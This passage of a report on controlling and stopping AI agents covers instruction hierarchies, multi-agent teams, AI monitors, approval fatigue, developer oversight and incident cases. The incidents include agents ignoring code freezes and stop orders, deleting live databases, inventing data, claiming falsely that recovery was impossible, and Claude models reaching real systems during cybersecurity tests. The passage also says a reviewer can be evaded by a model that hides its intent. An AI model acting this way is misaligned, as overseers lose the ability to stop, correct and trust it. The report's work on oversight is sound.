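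This supports the objection that better training will solve part of the problem, but 94% is too low for an emergency stop. Most of the conflicts were also about things like forbidden words or output formats. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some favoured the system message, some favoured the user and others showed no effect of rank. It leaves open whether such results apply to safety-critical conflicts.

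The hierarchy also makes stop orders harder to deliver. Developers train models to ignore instructions in a tool's output because attackers can plant them there. A model that learns this well should also ignore a genuine stop order that arrives the same way, as in Munirathinam's test. Operators therefore need to send stop orders through a channel that takes priority over the task and that outsiders cannot use.

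### Teams of agents

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

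The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no software could satisfy both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams of agents gave less weight to safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, software built by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

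Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work and were less likely to test the whole system, to discover that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it once they knew. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, though the link was weaker in the news task.

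Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap between teams and the single agent. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and to write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system. This brought most teams close to the single agent's level or above it.

The study covered only Anthropic's models and did not test stop orders. It is still relevant to controllability because the person who could order a stop may receive no warning if every agent checks only its own part, and a safety lead makes a warning more likely.

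### AI systems as monitors of other AI systems

The Japanese draft of 2017 allowed "other trustworthy AI systems" to supervise an AI system and act against it. Developers now do this routinely because agents produce more than people can read. In the study of teams, however, AI reviewers did not reliably make the work safer, even when instructed to look for safety problems. They ran on the same model as the agents they reviewed, so they may have missed the same problems.

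AI judges do well on narrow questions. McCauley and colleagues gave their judge a detailed scoring guide, and the judge's verdicts matched human labels on all 300 responses they checked. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three AI judges with human annotators on 200 cases from programming agents. The judges agreed well with people on simple checks, such as whether an agent had used excessive resources. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track all its actions through a long log. A monitor has to do the same kind of tracking to tell whether an agent is respecting a restriction. So did the judge in ControlBench, so that benchmark's failure rates are less certain.

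According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judges also treat an agent's confident statement that it has finished as evidence that it has. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judges often prefer an answer that follows the user over one that follows the higher-ranking system message. On one set of examples where the two often conflicted, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A monitor with this tendency might approve of an agent that finished the user's task despite its operator's order to stop.

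Some monitors look inside the model instead of reading its output. Anthropic's interpretability team has developed tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company already runs monitors based on them. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in the same month that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

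Monitoring is only one part of oversight. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, distinguish it from auditing a model before release and investigating incidents after they happen. A monitor that misses a failure may still leave a record that helps investigators. Limits on what the agent can access should not depend on the monitor, because they have to work even when the monitor misses a failure.

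## How people supervise AI agents in use

Users of an AI agent such as Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can interrupt it at any moment. Whether they do so when it matters depends on how closely they watch it and how much they already let it do without asking for approval. The evidence on how people supervise agents comes from usage records, interviews and surveys, mostly about programming, where agents spread first. Much of it comes from companies that sell agents, and it goes out of date quickly because the products keep changing.

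### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents that customers built on its models. Anthropic cannot group these calls into sessions. Privacy rules kept its staff from reading the records, so a Claude model classified them.

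At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user switched to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

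Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is usually described as moving from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The conclusion is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of people.

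Most turns are too short to need much watching, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Close supervision is hardest in the longest turns, and an average over all turns gives little information about them.

The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. These questions are useful because they reach users who aren't watching. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask, as in the off-switch game. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

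Many interruptions had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, people had enough help to carry on alone. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how well people catch harmful actions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 turns are heading for serious damage and users interrupt 90 turns. The rate is 9% whether they stop all 20 of the harmful turns or none of them.

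To tell these cases apart, someone would have to judge a random sample of turns, including uninterrupted ones. Even then, it would be hard to say whether a particular interruption was necessary, because nobody can see what would have happened without it.

In the sample of customers' agents, about 73% of tool calls seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks, at 67% of calls, than on the simplest, at 87%. Anthropic treats these human involvement figures as upper bounds because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none, although customers may also review work later in ways that Anthropic cannot observe.

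### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when an automated system repeatedly asks a person to confirm its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that Claude Code users stop paying close attention to what they approve after clicking "approve" enough times.

OpenAI has the same difficulty with its programming agent, Codex, which works freely inside a sandbox but needs permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 of which would have needed a person's approval. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take two hours, mostly spent on routine network requests and small scripts.

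Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but the approval rate alone isn't proof, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they do think about some questions, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. The best evidence of fatigue is a test in which Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one planted dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that followed 50 or more other requests.

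Many users turn off some or all approval requests. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a common language such as Python to run, which in practice permits almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found such rules among a sizable minority of OpenAI staff. A strict approval requirement can therefore provide less control than a looser one, because the people it annoys most switch it off.

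Both companies have responded by having another AI system decide most approval requests. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have run in "auto mode" by default. A classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. In OpenAI's sample, an AI reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests, and the agent stopped to ask a person only three times.

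In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them and people blocked 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because users had chosen their own mode and it included only flagged sessions.

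The classifier still missed 11% of the planted commands, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer offers no guarantee and does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the figures on routine commands support it, though they do not support dropping human approval everywhere. People who reject 39% of plans are evidently exercising some judgement, so it may be better to ask them to approve fewer, larger decisions, especially when an action is irreversible.

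### How developers oversee agents

Approving an agent's plan is useful only if the agent follows it, and some developers assume it will. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, each lasting about an hour. All of the developers used agents at work at least weekly. The researchers work at Microsoft. Twelve of the participants did too, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential projects.

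The participants began overseeing the agent before it started work by restricting what it could do, for example by listing things it must never delete, although some kept the default settings. They then planned the job with the agent and divided it into pieces small enough to test. During the run they could read the agent's log and stop it, and afterwards they reviewed the code. The initial restrictions are more control than oversight, and they are the only one of these measures that can prevent a mistake when nobody is watching.

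Developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and the others skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks finished so quickly that watching seemed unnecessary. Correcting the agent partway through was unreliable. One developer said the agent did not get back on track, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

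This may be consistent with Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often, because people can interrupt an agent without watching it closely. Developers in the interviews noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. That fits the finding that 17% of Claude Code interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. These signs help people notice an agent that keeps repeating itself without making progress, but not one that deletes the wrong file during a quick and otherwise orderly run.

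To save time in reviewing finished work, developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. This fails if the agent departs from the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Agents sometimes write the tests too, in which case one misunderstanding can affect both the code and the test that should expose it.
- They skimmed outputs, explanations and summaries for anything odd.
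- They trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked right.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much for anyone to check fully. That is fair to the developers, who also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that colleagues would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The last shortcut is still worrying, because it leads people to trust the agent most where they are least able to notice its mistakes. Participants came from well-resourced companies and delegated fairly small tasks, so the study may understate how hard it is to oversee an agent that works for hours.

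Waiting until the end to check an agent's work also gives early errors time to spread. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents on test tasks. The median error occurred about 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, and benchmark tasks differ from real work. Still, a person reading these records partway through would often have found something to question.

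### Whether review keeps pace with AI-written code

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set out to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer using AI, and by the end of the study it had roughly succeeded.

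Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout, humans approved about half of pull requests without a written comment. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

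These figures imply that for every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more real reviewing. But the number that no other person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught faults well, or the faults may take longer to appear. Both measures cover short periods and can miss security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other firms may have handed less of their reviewing to AI.

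*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

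### Limits that builders set in advance

Many organisations avoid part of this problem by giving agents little freedom. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents, analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. They collected the data between April and November 2025.

In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered this question, so the 68% is about 41 systems. Human evaluation was used for 74% of systems, but only 31 respondents answered that question, so this is 23 systems. Pan and colleagues describe these systems as depending mainly on people, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also used an AI judge. Human evaluation includes checks during development as well as supervision in use.

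The interviews show how builders limit the agents' autonomy. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. Some agents could only read data and suggest an action, which an engineer then carried out. Only one agent could explore without a fixed workflow. It did so in a sandbox, and its work had to pass automatic checks before being put into use.

These limits improve controllability because they prevent some failures even when the supervisor is inattentive. But a limit on the number of steps cannot stop a harmful first step. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents partly through their professional networks and caution against treating their percentages as estimates for all agents. Their survey also predates much of the growth in long-running agents.

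A customer who buys a finished AI agent has to rely on the developer's documentation to find out how to stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents, including approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops. The researchers used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the developers, but did not test how the agents behaved. An entry for an emergency stop is therefore evidence that the developer describes one, but it does not establish that the stop halts everything the agent is running. An agent may also have a stop that its developer never documented.

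Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries, and only four of the 30 agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers offered substantive comments. A buyer who wants to know how long an agent takes to stop, or whether stopping it also cancels scheduled jobs, will probably have to ask the company or test the agent.

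### Graduated autonomy: the Utah prescription pilot

Graduated autonomy means starting a system under close supervision and giving it more freedom as its record grows. Utah began a one-year pilot of this kind on 5 October 2026. An app from the company Nolla Health examines an adult's medical questionnaire and photographs of their face, and can prescribe treatment for mild to moderate acne. The app can choose from only eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

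For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out and can stop an unsuitable one. The physician still depends on the information in the file. For example, the app does not treat pregnant patients, but a patient who answers the pregnancy question wrongly may mislead both the software and the physician.

For the next 400 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them afterwards, weekly according to HealthDay but daily according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. If reviews are weekly, a patient might use the wrong medicine for a week before anyone notices, though the review can still limit the harm and protect later patients. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards would not be acceptable for a drug that can kill with the first dose, but it may be for a cream whose most likely side effects are redness and dryness.

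After the 500th patient, physicians check only a sample of prescriptions. KDXU describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10%. Sampling is much better at finding recurring faults than isolated ones. A random 10% sample would have a 10% chance of including any single bad prescription, but if the same fault affected ten patients, it would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

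A good record in the early stages is weak evidence about rare failures. The table shows how likely it is that even one serious error will occur for reviewers to find, assuming that errors strike patients independently:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of at least one in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
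| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If physicians find no serious errors in 500 patients, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.6%, which still allows up to 60 serious errors in 10,000 patients. This calculation assumes that physicians notice every error, which is optimistic after hundreds of unremarkable cases.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to Nolla's medical adviser, the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests can reveal rarer mistakes than the first 500 patients can, but they can't reveal every problem that arises when real patients photograph themselves and describe their own health. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that Nolla must report harmful events to the state within 24 hours and must also report how often the app's decisions agree with the physicians'.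 Reports of harm can reveal errors that the sample misses, if patients connect the harm with the medicine. The agreement rate is harder to interpret, because if doctors see the app's recommendation first, automation bias may make them more likely to agree with it.

Utah had already tried a similar arrangement for renewing existing prescriptions, using software from the company Doctronic. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months, the software's decisions generally matched those of physicians, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. Utah has since begun an independent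 review. For the acne pilot, a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews, which gives the company less opportunity to evaluate its own software.

The number of patients treated is a poor reason by itself to relax supervision, because it rises whether or not the system performs well. Two other companies with newly approved pilots in Utah need written permission from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Regulators could also require closer review again after a major software update, because one version's record is weaker evidence of how the next will perform.

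## Case reports of automated systems that had to be stopped

Usage records show how people ordinarily supervise AI agents but contain few serious failures. Case reports describe such failures one at a time, sometimes minute by minute. Each case can be examined for what monitoring showed, who could act, which countermeasure they had, how long it took, whether stopping the system made things safe, and what changed afterwards. The best-documented case involves trading software that followed fixed rules and contained no AI in today's sense. It is relevant because its operators, like those of an AI agent, had to notice that a fast automated system had gone wrong and then stop it.

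### Knight Capital's trading software

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings.

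Knight's program SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A new service was to start that day, but a technician had copied its code to only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so orders with that setting started it again on the eighth server. The old function was supposed to stop once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter it relied on and had not retested the function, so it kept sending orders. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

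Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and identified the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, raised no automatic alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where this one came from.

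Although the account had a $2 million limit, Knight had not linked it to any control that could block orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly, they passed $2 million within about a second and reached almost $150 million within a minute. Even a person who stopped the trading after one minute would have been too late, so only an automatic block could have held the positions near the limit.

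Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and its technology staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function then started there too. This spread the fault because nobody had yet found the cause, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible first step. Disconnecting the system first would have given them time to look for the cause.

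Knight was still at risk after the orders stopped, because it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its loss came from these positions.

SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, and Knight agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly generated price quotes from test data, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

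### Kill switches and trading halts in finance

Knight had broken the SEC's 2010 market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. The rule comes closer than most AI rules to requiring proof that controls work, because brokers must review their controls at least once a year and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

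Knight had weak evidence that its controls were adequate. Its compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Five months before the failure, the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule. The SEC held that this did not certify that the controls themselves complied. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to consider whether their own controls were adequate. It listed what the SEC expected, including controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

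Since January 2018, EU rules on algorithmic trading have required investment firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel at once any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Knight's staff lacked that information when they saw the positions growing. Kill functionality cannot reverse completed trades, such as the 4 million Knight made.

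Exchanges can halt trading even if the firm at fault has not noticed a problem. US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, though not late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day. Exchanges also pause trading in a single stock if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there. These halts respond to prices, so they can miss a malfunction that moves prices only a little. The SEC found only 37 of the 154 stocks in which Knight's orders dominated trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

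Finance therefore has several independent places to stop a faulty program. This is easier to arrange for share trading than for AI agents because orders pass through a limited number of regulated brokers and exchanges. An agent with a browser and a command line can affect thousands of services that have no common operator.

### AI agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, whose software builds applications from plain-language instructions, deleted a customer's live database. The database held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. The customer, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

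Lemkin had the authority to order the freeze, but the freeze was only a written instruction that the agent's model was supposed to follow. According to SaaStr, Replit's system had no way to enforce a true freeze at the time. Munirathinam found the same difference in an experiment between asking an agent to stop and having software end its loop. Replit's agent could also access the live data directly, because Replit then used one database for both development and the published application, which Lemkin had not realised.

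Lemkin discovered the deletion on his ninth day of working with the agent, but the published accounts do not say how long after the event that was. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that by the eighth day he had already learned to expect unauthorised changes, overwritten code and invented data. After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. SaaStr adds that the agent lacked access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its claim about the rollback may have been a guess. Tom's Hardware also quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked". This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model can generate a plausible explanation without any reliable record of the cause. For the same reason, an operator should check the backups directly before accepting an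 agent's claim that data is lost.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now documents the separation, which is the most important of these changes because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers can also restore a live database to an earlier point, but the Core plan keeps only seven days of history.

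Nine months later, an agent from the company Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. Nobody can be expected to notice, understand and stop a deletion in nine seconds, so the only useful countermeasures were ones that could block it beforehand or reverse it afterwards.

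The hosting company, Railway, let customers undo a deletion within 48 hours, but only if they had made it through its website. The agent sent its command through an interface for other programs, where deletion was immediate and permanent, as Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog. Railway nevertheless recovered the data, and it has since applied the 48-hour delay to that interface too. An inspector who had tested the undo only on the website would have missed the problem.

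A smaller incident in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to stop an agent remotely. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's AI laboratory, had connected the agent OpenClaw to her e-mail and told it to ask before acting. PC Gamer quotes her as saying that it raced through deleting her inbox and that she could not stop it from her phone. She had to run to the computer that hosted it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said that the software lost her instruction to ask first when it compressed the conversation history to save space, and that the agent continued despite repeated orders to stop.

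Yue saw the problem immediately, had undisputed authority over her own agent and knew more about AI safety than almost any other user, but she had no working control within reach. The evidence is one person's account, but it clearly illustrates why Li and colleagues want restrictions to persist throughout a task.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis created a hazard by stopping in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small.

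According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals over the day. The cars had little trouble at first, but at about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited where they were, and Fortune (2025) reports that some had stopped in the middle of intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

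Even a modest excess of requests can cause long waits. If remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 130 arrive, 900 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the last will wait nine minutes. The real figures are not public, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.

Waiting is a reasonable safe state for a single car in doubt at a quiet junction, but it was not safe for a large fleet during a city emergency. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Waymo car obstructed the fire department. One car stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a street near a working fire, and a third was in the way at the substation where the outage had begun. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared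 with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the suspension stopped new trips but did not clear the streets.

The emergency responders who needed the cars moved had no direct control over them. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it probably on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Firefighters can move a car themselves if Waymo releases control to them, but this takes them away from the fire. The mayor eventually contacted the company, as he had also had to do in June 2025 after five calls to the hotline brought no effective response.

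Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says at least 63 cars had to be retrieved. It seems to have confused stops with cars when it stated that over 1,500 taxis stalled, since only 829 were in the area. Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. The 96% figure is hard to interpret because Waymo has not disclosed how long the stops lasted, and a three-minute stop in a side street counts the same as a 40-minute stop in front of an ambulance.

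Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in confirmation requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. In effect, the company has reduced human oversight in unusual conditions to make the fleet safer, which is sensible if the cars handle dark signals as well as it believes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that members of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo in March 2026 and doubted that its promises were enough.

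The state has set time limits, which general AI rules lack. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes regulations that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. They partly implement an earlier state law, so the power cut was not the only reason for them. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may receive it in time and still block the street.

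### Cybersecurity tests with an open connection

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Both companies believed that the environment was cut off from networks, and neither had checked this adequately.

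In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reports that the runs involved lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. Anyone watching them live would have had time to intervene. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of records afterwards. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

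*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a stop that came quickly once the company reviewed its records. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found signs of internet access and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, and on 27 July it notified the partner and the affected organisations. The two organisations it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed anything themselves.

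The review relied on an AI agent to search 141,006 test runs, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation group, and this led it to the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

The models did not reliably stop themselves. One model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record, it usually continued. In the January incident, the model tried to abort its task but could not. Test environments should therefore allow both the model and the operator to end the task.

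Halting the tests prevented further access, but the affected organisations still had repairs to make. Anthropic also paused outside tests of unreleased models while it added safeguards. Partners must now verify that an environment is isolated before each evaluation, state the permitted targets in the prompt and monitor the run continuously. A new classifier blocks attempts to leave the environment, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the earlier incidents, the real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviews records afterwards would have missed one of the three main incidents. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. If so, the most valuable check would have been a connection test before each run, which takes little effort and needs no judgement about the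 model.

### What recurs across the cases

| Case | First available sign | When people stopped it | What outlasted the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | E-mails from 8:01 a.m. | About 10:15 a.m. | Unwanted shares and a $460 million loss |
| Replit | Unauthorised changes by the eighth day | Too late to prevent the deletion | Missing data, later recovered |
| OpenClaw | The owner saw e-mails disappearing | When she reached the computer | Any e-mails already deleted |
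| PocketOS | None reported before the deletion | Too late to prevent it | 30 hours of disruption |
| Waymo | Dark signals from noon, a surge in requests at 5 p.m. | Service suspended at 5:55 p.m. | Cars still blocking streets |
| Anthropic's tests | Records from January 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Repairs at outside organisations |

Lasting effects are the most consistent feature of these cases, although people would rarely have reported a stop that left no damage. Some effects were more reversible than others. Lemkin and PocketOS got their data back because copies survived, whereas Knight could only sell its positions at a loss.

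Slow detection was central at Knight and at Anthropic, where nobody was reading the records that contained the evidence. It mattered less elsewhere. Waymo knew about the dark signals for hours before the backlog formed, and Yue watched her e-mails disappear. Better monitoring would not have helped her without a control that worked from her phone.

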